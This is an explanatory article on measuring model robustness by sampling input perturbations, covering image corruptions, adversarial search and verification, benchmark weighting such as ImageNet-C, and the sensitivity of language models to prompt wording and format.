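# Measuring model robustness with sampled perturbations: how the perturbation rule, the metric and the aggregation shape the result

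## What does it mean to measure robustness by sampling perturbations?

Robustness is the degree to which a trained model keeps giving correct answers when its input changes in ways that ought not to matter. People can usually recognise a stop sign in a slightly blurred photograph, or answer a question they know the answer to however it is worded, but models often fail at both. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (Brown, Curtis and Goodwin, 2021), a guide for evaluators in the US Department of Defense, lists image blur and background noise in audio among the common corruptions that significantly reduce performance. Language models have a similar weakness. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that performance on widely used benchmarks falls by up to about 21% when the input is changed without altering its meaning.

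In an ordinary test, an evaluator runs the model on test items, which are inputs with known correct answers that the developers did not use in training. The share of correct outputs is the model's *clean accuracy*. If the test set is large and varied enough, clean accuracy estimates how often the model will be right on new inputs of the same kind. It does not show what the model would do with slightly altered copies of the test items. To find out, the evaluator has to run the model on altered copies too. There are usually far too many possible copies to try them all, so a common approach is to draw some at random.

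### From one test item to one number

Suppose the correct answer y for a photograph x is "stop sign". The evaluator makes ten copies, adds a little random noise to the pixels of each, and gives them to the model. The model answers correctly on nine, so the score for this photograph is 0.9. This small example already includes every choice the method requires.

A *perturbation* is a change to the input that should not change the correct answer, though sometimes it does. A photograph of a cat turned upside down still shows a cat, but a handwritten 6 turned upside down is a 9, so a model that then answers "9" is correct. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) treats perturbations as cases of what software testers call a metamorphic relation, a rule about how the output should change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way. Here the rule is that the label stays the same.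 The rule also applies to text. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), which tests 23 language models, swaps words for synonyms or rearranges sentences, for instance from active to passive, without changing the conditions under which they are true.

The evaluator also needs a *perturbation rule*, which fixes the set of allowed perturbations and the probability of drawing each one. For the photograph, the rule might shift every pixel by a random amount between −0.03 and +0.03, with all amounts equally likely. The 0.03 is the *budget*, the largest change allowed. Drawing the amounts from a bell curve cut off at the same budget would be a different rule. It would put more of the draws close to the original image, so the same model could get a different score. *SEAM* (2024), a benchmark for tasks that span several documents, applies a rule to text. It lists features of a prompt that an evaluator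 would otherwise fix arbitrarily, such as the phrasing of the instruction, gives each a set of possible values and draws from that set uniformly. Uniform drawing is a substantive choice because it gives a rarely used phrasing the same weight as a common one.

The *metric* is the score for the model's output on one perturbed input. The simplest metric is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but the score can also be graded. The *aggregation rule* is the function that combines many scores into one, such as the mean, a quantile or the worst case. The evaluator has to aggregate twice, once over the perturbations of each item and once over the items.

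In symbols, let f be the model, r the perturbation rule and m the metric. For each test item xᵢ with answer yᵢ, the evaluator draws k perturbations δᵢ₁, …, δᵢₖ from r and computes

sᵢⱼ = m( f(xᵢ + δᵢⱼ), yᵢ )  (the score on one perturbed input)

Sᵢ = inner( sᵢ₁, …, sᵢₖ )  (the score for one test item)

S = outer( S₁, …, Sₙ )  (the score for the model)

The plus sign in xᵢ + δᵢⱼ means literal addition for pixel noise, but not for every perturbation. Brown and colleagues point out that a perturbation can also be a transformation such as a rotation or a loss of resolution, and for a language model xᵢ + δᵢⱼ may mean question i in wording j. The rule r may also depend on the item. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of camera noise, which can be heavier in the dark regions of an image, so a night scene and a noon scene call for different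 distributions.

When the metric is 1 or 0 and the inner rule is a mean, Sᵢ estimates the model's *probabilistic robustness* at xᵢ, which is the probability that its answer is correct when a perturbation is drawn from r. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, interprets this probability as the long-run proportion of harmless perturbations among independent draws. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, had earlier proposed a more general version, the probability that a network violates a stated property when its inputs come from a given distribution. Averaging Sᵢ over the test items gives a figure for the whole model. Neither mean is required, and Zhao notes that the inner one can be replaced by measures that give more weight to bad outcomes, such as an average over the worst few per cent of draws.

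### Two models and ten versions of a test

An invented example shows how much the aggregation rule matters. Suppose an evaluator puts the same questions into ten prompt templates, each with a fixed wording and layout. Model A answers 90% of the questions correctly under nine templates and 30% under the tenth, while Model B answers 80% correctly under all ten.

| Aggregation over the ten versions | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
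| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 84 | 80 | A |
| Median | 90 | 80 | A |
| 20th percentile | 90 | 80 | A |
| 10th percentile | 30 | 80 | B |
| Worst case | 30 | 80 | B |

(The evaluator here has averaged over questions first and combines the versions second, the reverse of the order in the formula. With two means the order makes no difference; with other rules it can.)

Here, the pth percentile is the smallest score such that at least p% of versions score at or below it. Model A scores 30 on one of the ten versions and its next lowest score is 90, so its 10th percentile is 30 and its 20th is 90. Much statistical software interpolates instead, placing the lowest of the ten scores at 0%, the highest at 100% and the rest at equal steps between. The 10th percentile then lies nine tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest. For model A that gives 30 + 0.9 × 60 = 84, which puts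 A ahead of B on the 10th percentile too. With only ten versions, then, which model looks more robust can depend on a software package's default setting. The problem shrinks as the pool of versions grows, and some real pools are larger. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), which presents a way to estimate such quantiles without running every combination, covers 100 templates for each of 15 models.

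The mean depends on the perturbation rule. A's mean is 84 if all ten templates are equally likely. If the bad template has probability p, A's mean is 90 − 60p, which is below 80 when p exceeds one sixth. An evaluator who knows that a fifth of users write in the bad template's format should therefore report 78 for A and rank B first, even though the twenty accuracies are unchanged.

Both rankings are valid, but they suit different users. A is the better choice for someone whose requests are spread evenly over the ten formats and who can tolerate an occasional bad batch. For a customer whose software always sends the tenth format, A is right 30% of the time, regardless of its mean across all ten.

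### Searching and proving

Sampling is one of three ways to study what perturbations do to a model, and the other two answer different questions.

The first alternative is to search for the most damaging perturbation. For an image classifier, the search usually follows the gradient of the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. The gradient indicates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. *Adversarial accuracy* is the share of test items that the model still gets right after such a search. Evaluators want a stricter measure, robust accuracy, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) defines as the share of inputs on which the prediction stays correct under *every* perturbation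 within a given budget. A search can miss a damaging perturbation, so adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the bound can be very loose. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared training methods and found that one image classifier kept 33.45% accuracy against a twenty-step PGD search but 0% against a different search of the same length.

Searching and sampling can also give different scores when both work perfectly. If one of a million equally likely perturbations of an image fools the model, the worst-case score for that image is 0 and the probability of a correct answer is 0.999999. If no perturbation fools the model, both are 1. So the worst-case score can never exceed the probabilistic one for any distribution that stays within the budget. Wang and colleagues prove that this also holds for averages over inputs. Which score is relevant depends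 partly on whether somebody is trying to make the model fail. Brown and colleagues advise reporting both, and recommend worst-case tests even where an attacker is unlikely, because these tests may reveal vulnerabilities that random draws do not.

The second alternative is to prove that no damaging perturbation exists. A proof covers every input in a specified region, whereas a test checks only one input, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. The leading programs compute bounds on the network's outputs that hold for the whole region. If the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the proof is done. If the bounds are too loose for that, the program splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a particular neuron is active, and bounds each case separately.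 Given enough time, a complete method of this kind ends with either a proof or a counterexample. A search has no such guarantee, because failing to find a violation does not prove that there is none, as the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) stresses.

Proving robustness can take too long. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six image classifiers that were trained to make them provable. The winning program was allowed 1,000 seconds per image and left 2,994 of 60,000 cases undecided. For one network, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255, it proved 66.04% of the test images safe and ran out of time on 6.58%, so the true share of safe images is between 66.04% and 72.62%. For a wider version of the same network, the range is 60.28%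 to 74.61%. Because the second range contains the first, the proofs don't settle which network is more robust. Model size is also an obstacle. The competition's sentence classifiers have about 4,000 parameters, while the language models in *Same Meaning, Different Scores* have up to about 235 billion. Much of sampling's appeal is that it only requires running the model.

### Adversarial training

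The search for damaging perturbations has a second use, as a way of training. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters θ so as to lower the average loss L on the training data. *Adversarial training* first replaces each training input by the worst perturbed version that a search can find within the budget γ:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum, over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ, of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

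Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the perturbation. At each step the trainer runs a PGD search on the current batch of images, then updates the parameters on the images it returns, so the model trains on inputs chosen to make it fail. The search only approximates the maximum. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists this among the method's drawbacks, because finding the worst perturbation of a deep network's input is a nonconvex problem, so a search can stop at a local maximum.

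Zhang and colleagues trained the same kind of network with ordinary and adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each pass through the data took 3 seconds with ordinary training and 30 with adversarial training. The table gives percentages. The search is AutoAttack, a suite of attacks, and the random noise is uniform and changes each pixel by at most 0.03.

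| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under search | Correct under random noise, among images first classified correctly | Correct under random noise, among all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 92.6 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 83.5 |

The ordinary model shows the most extreme gap between searching and sampling. The search causes it to fail on every image, while modest random noise barely affects its accuracy. Adversarial training raises accuracy under search to 46% but lowers clean accuracy by eleven points.

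At a noise budget of 0.03, whether adversarial training also helps against random noise depends on whether one counts the images that a model gets wrong before any noise is added. Zhang and colleagues exclude them because they don't consider staying wrong a form of robustness, and the adversarially trained model is ahead on their measure. The last column multiplies their figure by clean accuracy, which counts those images as wrong on every noisy copy, and there the adversarially trained model is nine points behind. At a budget of 0.12, it leads on both measures, by 94.85% to 47.07% on theirs and by about 80% to 45% over all images.

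## Which perturbations should be sampled for images and sensor data?

An evaluator who writes a perturbation rule makes at least five decisions, some of them by default. For a classifier that will read road signs through a camera on a car, the table gives one simple choice for each decision and the assumption behind it.

| Decision | A simple choice | What the evaluator assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
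| Which changes to allow | Sensor noise, blur and rain | Car cameras meet these changes, and none of them alters what the sign means |
| How large they may be | No pixel moves by more than 0.03 | Larger changes are rare, or would make the sign unreadable |
| How probable each one is | All equally likely | The changes are equally common, or failures under them matter equally |
| Whether they depend on the input | The same noise for every image | The sensor is as noisy at night as at noon |
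| Whether they combine | One change per image | Rain, darkness and blur do not occur together |

Testing one change at a time shows which change does the harm, and it requires fewer tests than combining changes. Fifteen kinds of change at five strengths give 75 conditions. Applying two different kinds in sequence gives 5,250, because blur followed by noise produces a different image than noise followed by blur. But testing only single changes provides no direct evidence of how a model performs when changes occur together, such as rain at night.

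Most perturbation rules for images either add random noise of limited size to the pixels or imitate a specific problem, such as fog or camera shake. Pixel noise is better understood theoretically.

### Noise inside a norm ball

Pixel noise adds one number to each of an image's d values, where d counts every pixel in every colour channel. A CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A *norm* condenses the d changes into a single size, and a *norm ball* is the set of all perturbations up to a given size. Two norms are especially common:

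‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|  (the largest change to any one value)

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²)  (the Euclidean distance)

A norm ball can describe a physical process. When a camera stores brightness in steps of width Δ, rounding moves each value by at most Δ/2, and engineers often model the error as uniform within that range. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, used this model to predict how coarsely a photograph can be stored before a deep network's prediction changes. For most of their images, the prediction stayed the same at 3 bits. They also studied the ℓ₁ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. A typical draw from an ℓ₁ ball changes a few values a lot and the rest hardly at all, much like salt-and-pepper noise.

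The ball fixes only which perturbations are possible, so the evaluator still has to choose how likely each one is. Zhang and colleagues use uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, the last of which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the Gaussian bell curve. If all three have the same standard deviation σ, they differ mainly in how often they produce extreme values. In a CIFAR-10 image, Laplace noise moves about eleven of the 3,072 values by more than 4σ. Gaussian noise moves only about one value that far in every five images, and uniform noise never goes beyond 1.73σ. The difference might matter for a model that depends heavily on a few pixels. It hardly matters for a model whose output depends a little on every pixel, because many small independent contributions add up to nearly the same bell curve whatever their individual shape.

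The standard deviation of the noise usually matters more than the shape of its distribution, and noise distributions with the same budget can have different standard deviations. At a budget of 0.03, uniform noise has a standard deviation of 0.017, while Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, cut off at that budget, has a standard deviation of about 0.010.

### Why random noise seldom points in a damaging direction

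Geometry largely explains the gap between searching for perturbations and sampling them. Suppose the boundary where the classifier changes its answer is flat near a given photograph, and its nearest point is a distance r away in the direction of the unit vector u. A perturbation δ reaches the boundary only if its component along u (u·δ) is at least r. A perfect search picks δ = r·u, which has length r.

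Now suppose δ has length ε and a random direction, with all directions equally likely. Its squared components along d perpendicular axes add up to ε², and since no axis is special, each averages ε²/d. The component along u is therefore typically about ε/√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, and the angle between the noise and u is typically 89 degrees. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, √d is 388, and the angle is typically within about 0.15 degrees of a right angle.

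As the number of dimensions d grows, the component of the noise along u, the direction of the shortest damaging perturbation, approaches a normal distribution with standard deviation ε/√d, where ε is the noise length. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* shows this for uniform draws from a Euclidean ball of radius ε. If the shortest damaging perturbation has length r, the probability of crossing the boundary is then about 1 − Φ(r√d/ε), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On CIFAR-10, noise ten times as long as that perturbation crosses in roughly one draw in 70 million, and noise fifty times as long crosses in about 13% of draws.

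Real boundaries are curved, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that the factor √d still holds if the curvature is small enough, and their measurements on deep image classifiers fit this result. They also analysed an attacker who may search only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. The shortest damaging perturbation is then about √(d/m) times r. If m is 1% of d, that is about ten times r, which may still be too faint to see, compared with about √d times r for a single random direction.

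The factor also depends on the model. Franceschi and colleagues give the extreme case of a linear classifier that uses only one pixel. When the change per pixel is limited, only the change to that pixel affects the output, so random noise can do nearly as much damage as a search.

This geometry explains the wide gap between the results of search and random noise for the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier. It also means that a high score under small pixel noise is weak evidence of anything beyond robustness to that noise, since a model can score well even when its decision boundary lies very close to the photographs.

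In high dimensions, a rule that samples uniformly from all noise of length up to ε in practice tests noise of length close to ε, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional Euclidean ball lies near its surface. With d = 3,072, fewer than one uniform draw in a trillion is shorter than 0.99ε. An evaluator who believes that most disturbances are slight therefore has to draw the length first and then the direction.

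### What a size limit leaves out

The size of a perturbation is a poor guide to whether it preserves the correct answer. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) applies Gaussian noise, motion blur and a change of colour saturation to a photograph of a rose hip. The maximum change to any value is 240/255 in each case, almost the whole brightness range, yet the picture still shows a rose hip. A fourth perturbation with the same maximum change turns it into a picture of a different class. Any limit on the maximum change that allows the blur therefore also allows the fourth perturbation, for which "rose hip" is the wrong answer.

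They propose to measure direction as well as size. For each direction from the photograph towards a training image of another class, their method divides how far the perturbation moves in that direction by an estimate of how far it could go before the label changes. The perturbation's threat is the largest of these ratios. Blur and noise have low threat even when they are large. The method needs labelled training images, and it defines a set of allowed changes without probabilities, so anyone sampling from the set would still have to choose a distribution.

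Label-changing perturbations are less of a concern with random pixel noise than with a search, because a random draw is also nearly at right angles to those directions. But random noise also misses perturbations worth testing, such as blur. A norm ball of that size contains the blurred photograph, but a uniform draw will almost never produce it. To test blur, an evaluator has to include it explicitly in the perturbation rule.

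### ImageNet-C and its equal weights

Speech researchers have long done this, testing their systems with street noise, background chatter and wind. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, brought the approach to image classifiers with ImageNet-C, which became the standard test of its kind. They applied 15 artificial corruptions to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 classes:

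- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severity levels. Corruptions vary randomly even at the same severity, so the fog differs from image to image. Each image receives one corruption, plus the light JPEG compression applied to all saved files.

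Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by approximately how often each occurs in the real world. But their benchmark's score gives all 15 corruption types equal weight, after dividing the errors on each type by those of an older network, AlexNet. As with prompt phrasings, using equal weights assumes something about frequency or importance. Four of the 15 types are blurs, so blur makes up 27% of the score and brightness 7%. The most severe fog appears as often as the mildest. These proportions could be quite wrong for some cameras, even if they suit others.

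The weights matter because models rank differently under different corruptions. In *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) ranked all 6,466 distinct networks in a catalogue of small designs, all trained in the same way, by their accuracy under each corruption at the middle severity, using the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. The rankings for different kinds of corruption were mostly uncorrelated.

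### Corruptions that overlap

Some of the 15 types test nearly the same ability. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measure this by asking whether training on one corruption helps with another. For corruptions a and b, they train three copies of a network: one partly on images with a, one partly on images with b, and a standard one on clean images only. Let R_b be a network's accuracy under b divided by its clean accuracy. The overlap is the average of two ratios, or zero if that average is negative:

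[ R_b(trained on a) − R_b(standard) ] / [ R_b(trained on b) − R_b(standard) ]

and the same expression with a and b exchanged.

In an invented example, the standard network keeps 40% of its accuracy under motion blur, a network trained on motion blur keeps 90%, and one trained on defocus blur keeps 80%. Training on defocus blur therefore gains 40 points, compared with 50 for training on motion blur, a ratio of 0.8. If the ratio is 0.6 when the two blurs are swapped, the overlap is the average of the two ratios, 0.7.

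The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly. The corruptions that damage fine texture, which include the noises, the blurs and pixelation, also overlapped substantially. Laugros and colleagues put those eight types in one group and the other seven in a second, then compared an ordinary network with four trained for robustness. The table gives errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better. The last two columns show errors on two new corruptions that overlap with none of the 15: a uniform border around the image and a uniform square over part of it.

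| Training | Noise, blur and pixelation | Other seven types | Border | Square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| Also on restyled images (SIN) | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| Mixtures of simple transformations (AugMix) | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| Learned, damaging noise (ANT) | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| Distortions made inside a network (DeepAugment) | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

All four methods helped more with the texture group than with the other seven types, and three of them made the network worse on both new corruptions. Laugros and colleagues attribute the uneven gains to the benchmark's imbalance, since several of these methods were evaluated on it. That is plausible, but noise may simply be easier to train for than fog. Either way, the weights affect the ranking. ANT beats AugMix on the full benchmark because eight of the 15 corruption types are in the texture group.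 AugMix would be ahead if that group's share fell below about a third.

### Do synthetic corruptions predict natural ones?

Overlap can also help in choosing a better set of corruptions. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) started from 40 synthetic corruptions and grouped those with similar patterns of overlap into six categories, including blurs, lighting changes, colour distortions and spatial transformations. As a check, they measured how much accuracy 21 models lost under each corruption. The losses had an average correlation of 0.67 within a category and 0.10 between categories.

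They then built thousands of small synthetic benchmarks by drawing corruptions at random from chosen categories. For each benchmark, they computed the correlation, across the 21 models, between the accuracy lost on it and the accuracy lost on each of five collections of natural images. The collections were sketches, artistic renditions, objects in unusual positions, photographs selected because models get them wrong, and new images gathered by repeating ImageNet's collection process.

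Benchmarks that covered more categories of corruption correlated better with the natural collections. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.668 when the six came from two categories and 0.716 when one came from each of the six categories. Three from each, 18 in all, gave 0.748. Unequal numbers per category made the prediction worse. ImageNet-C reached 0.702, slightly less than the average for six corruptions that cover every category. It did better than the new benchmarks on the repeat of ImageNet, at 0.857 against 0.785, and the study does not explain why.

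These differences are small for a sample of 21 models. A single correlation of 0.70 from that many models has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.87, though comparing benchmarks on the same models removes some of the uncertainty. A sketch of a dog is also very different from a photo taken through a dirty lens.

The benchmark's weather effects suggest using it to predict how models will perform in real bad weather. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) made a comparison closer to that use in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* Their models were trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, to label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The researchers tested them on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at middle severity, and on real photographs of similar scenes at night and in rain, snow and fog.

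Average performance under the synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance in the real conditions. The individual pairs varied much more:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. A synthetic corruption therefore does not necessarily represent the condition it is named after, and an evaluator who cares about fog should check against some real fog. The overall correlation does not justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers need not collect images in bad conditions. They compare performance itself, not the loss relative to clean images, so part of the correlation may only reflect that better models do better on all images.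 A correlation also concerns the order of the models, so it could be perfect even if every model made twice as many mistakes in real snow as in synthetic snow.

### Training on perturbations that resemble the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 corruptions and ask researchers who do so to declare it, because fitting the tested types would make a model look more robust than it is. They permit training on other distortions, but these can resemble the tested ones, as Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) show with motion blur in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on images overlaid with shifted or rotated copies of themselves. No training image contained motion blur, but the overlaid copies look rather like it. These classifiers did far better on motion blur than one trained on clean images,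 while training on colour changes brought no gain.

To test this more widely, they trained networks on 512 combinations of nine simple transformations. For each combination, they measured how close its nearest sample was to a given corruption, using a network's internal features to judge similarity. They used the nearest sample rather than the average because a few similar training images are enough to reduce errors. In one experiment, errors on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between this distance and the error rate was above 0.6.

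Mintun and colleagues then built a second benchmark. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C's, adjusting the severities so that both benchmarks were about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table shows error rates in per cent. Patch Gaussian adds noise in square patches, and AutoAugment uses transformations selected by an algorithm to improve clean accuracy.

| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
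| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| SIN | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Every special training method did worse on the dissimilar corruptions. Patch Gaussian, which had been level with AugMix, fell to last of the seven, and its advantage over ordinary training shrank from 8.8 points to 1.1. Five models whose robustness came from other sources, such as larger training sets, showed no consistent decline, which supports resemblance as the explanation. However, the combination of DeepAugment and AugMix kept more than half of its advantage, so some of the benefit of these methods does carry over.

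As a remedy, Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruption types like any other data and keeping some for a final test. Hendrycks and Dietterich had supplied four extra types for use during development, but these, such as Gaussian blur, resemble the 15 too closely for that purpose.

Since then, much larger training sets have made the rule against training on the test corruptions hard to apply. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, note that image collections from the web already contain blur, noise, snow and compression, and they found close matches to ImageNet-C's images in one of them, LAION. A high score may then mean that a model copes with unfamiliar changes, or that it has seen these changes many times. The distinction matters a great deal to someone who wants to predict performance under a disturbance that nobody has thought of, but hardly at all to an evaluator who wants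 to know how a camera will perform in fog, because a model that learned fog from the web will be just as useful there.

LAION-C serves the second purpose. Its six distortions are deliberately strange. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with image patches like stickers. The accuracies of nine models pretrained on web images had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10 on older benchmarks, so it separates models better. But these distortions are not common in practice, so the average over them doesn't estimate how often a model would fail in real use.

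Distortions also stop being novel once a model has trained on them. When Li and colleagues trained a large model on the six distortions, its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on the sticker images and from 45.2% to 80.6% on the mosaics, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed. They ask developers not to train on LAION-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made the same request about ImageNet-C six years earlier.

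## Which perturbations should be sampled for language models?

With images, an evaluator can start from a norm ball, because a small change in pixel values is usually a small change in the picture. Text has no comparable distance. The nearest candidate is edit distance, the number of character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one string into another. Deleting "not" from a question takes four edits, counting the space, and can reverse the answer, while a faithful paraphrase may change half the characters without changing the answer. *perturber* (Tran, 2026), which presents a catalogue of 68 text perturbations from IBM, compared edit distance with a language model's judgments of whether altered texts kept the same meaning. The rank correlation was only −0.37.

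A change that looks trivial to a person can also alter a language model's input substantially. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, and one typo may turn a common word into several rare fragments.

Evaluators therefore usually define the allowed perturbations by kind rather than by size. The table lists the common kinds, an example of each applied to the question "At sea level, at what temperature does water boil?", and one way each can spoil a question.

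| Kind | Example | How it can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typos | "at what temprature does watre boil?" | The typo hits the one word that the answer depends on |
| Spacing | "at what temper ature does water boil?" | The space splits a number, a formula or a variable name |
| Padding characters | Five quotation marks before and after the question | The text looks like a quotation, not a request |
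| Option order | "100 °C" moves from option A to option C | "All of the above" no longer comes last |
| Added context | "You are a sailor." in front of the question | The model treats it as an instruction about how to answer |
| Paraphrase | "How hot must water be to boil at sea level?" | The new wording drops a condition or gives a hint |
| Template | "Q:" and "A:" in place of "Question:" and "Answer:" | The new template asks for a different form of answer |

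Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can change the letter of the correct answer, so the answer key has to be updated to match. *Brittlebench* cites several studies in which reordering the options changed scores, but does not test this perturbation itself.

### What counts as the same question

Programming languages are the easiest case because their rules determine what a change does. *Evaluating perturbation robustness of generative systems that use COBOL code inputs* (Ackerman, Ibraheem et al., 2025) presents perturbations for a system that translates COBOL, an old business language, into Java. COBOL ignores capitalization in variable names and distinguishes only two levels of indentation, so changing the capitalization or shifting a line within its level cannot change what the program does.

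The software that makes a perturbation can also introduce unintended changes. For example, one COBOL tool converts some programs to another layout and back to find the names it should capitalise. This can move line breaks and add spaces after commas, so a drop in the score might come from those changes rather than the capitals. A perturbation can also remove useful information without changing what the program does. Replacing a descriptive variable name with gibberish, for instance, removes a clue that a human translator would use too.

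English has no such rulebook, so evaluators need another criterion. *Brittlebench* accepts a perturbation if the expected answer stays the same and the question keeps all the information needed to reach it. Tran uses a stricter criterion, that the original and perturbed texts must mean the same thing. Adding a persona such as "You are a sailor" to a question about the boiling point of water meets the first criterion because the answer stays the same, but fails the second because the message changes.

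The pass rates differ accordingly. For *Brittlebench*, GPT-5 judged 2,400 questions altered with the four word-level perturbations that seemed most likely to do damage (typos, dropped function words such as "of" and "to", merged words and split words). It found that all but five, or 99.8%, kept all crucial information. Three human annotators labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them in 94% of cases. In Tran's check, a Llama model accepted every padding and formatting change but only 74% of word-level changes, and it often rejected added context. Those percentages are rough because they come from six source texts. The 99.8% figure, however, does not cover added context, where the two criteria disagree most.

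A failed check matters because it penalises a model that has done nothing wrong. Suppose a share q of the perturbed questions no longer has the original answer. If the model gets a share a of the sound questions right and a share b of the spoiled ones, the evaluator measures

(1 − q)a + qb

which is q(a − b) too low. With q = 5%, a = 80% and b = 20%, the model seems to lose three points to perturbations that it in fact handles perfectly. Worst-case scores suffer more. If each version of a question has a 1% chance of being spoiled and the evaluator draws 20 versions, about 18% of questions have at least one spoiled version, and it takes only one to bring a question's worst-case score down to 0.

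At a failure rate of 0.2%, the error in an average is negligible, but the check covered only multiple-choice questions. *Brittlebench* also perturbed HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, where word-level perturbations reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied broken words from the prompt into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number", which is harmless in an English sentence but causes a syntax error in a program. The drop therefore mostly measures whether a model repairs the names without being asked, and is weak evidence about whether it can still solve the task.

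A template can also make a question unanswerable. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training models to handle varied prompts, gives the example "What is this question asking for? Where is the Eiffel Tower?", for which the correct answer is "other location". No model could produce that label unless the prompt listed the categories. Sadrieh removed such templates by hand because they would have lowered the worst-template scores and exaggerated the models' sensitivity.

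### Early experiments with formats and wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, so they didn't have to check whether the meaning had changed. Their grammar describes a format by its field names (such as "Passage"), the separator after each name, the spacing between fields, capitalization and list numbering. Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same structure and differ only in the other features.

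"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" drew ten equivalent prompt formats for each of 53 tasks and tested models from the Llama 2 and Falcon families and GPT-3.5. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest gap for Llama 2 13B was 76. In one task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led the other by at least two points under one format, it trailed by at least two points under another about 14% of the time.

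Even within a defined grammar of formats, the similarity of two formats predicted little about how close their accuracies would be. Sclar and colleagues also changed formats one feature at a time, in two steps, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as expected by chance.

In *The language of prompting*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023) instead varied the wording, using 550 hand-written prompts that differ in mood, tense, voice, modal verb or choice of synonym. On a set of film reviews, OPT 30B, an early open model, scored 82.3% when the prompts used "may" and 66.0% when they used "might". An instruction-tuned version of the model, trained on examples of instructions and good responses, scored between 92% and 93% whatever the modal verb. However, hand-written prompts can still differ in meaning. For example, "Must you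 find this movie review positive?" is a different question from "Do you find this movie review positive?"

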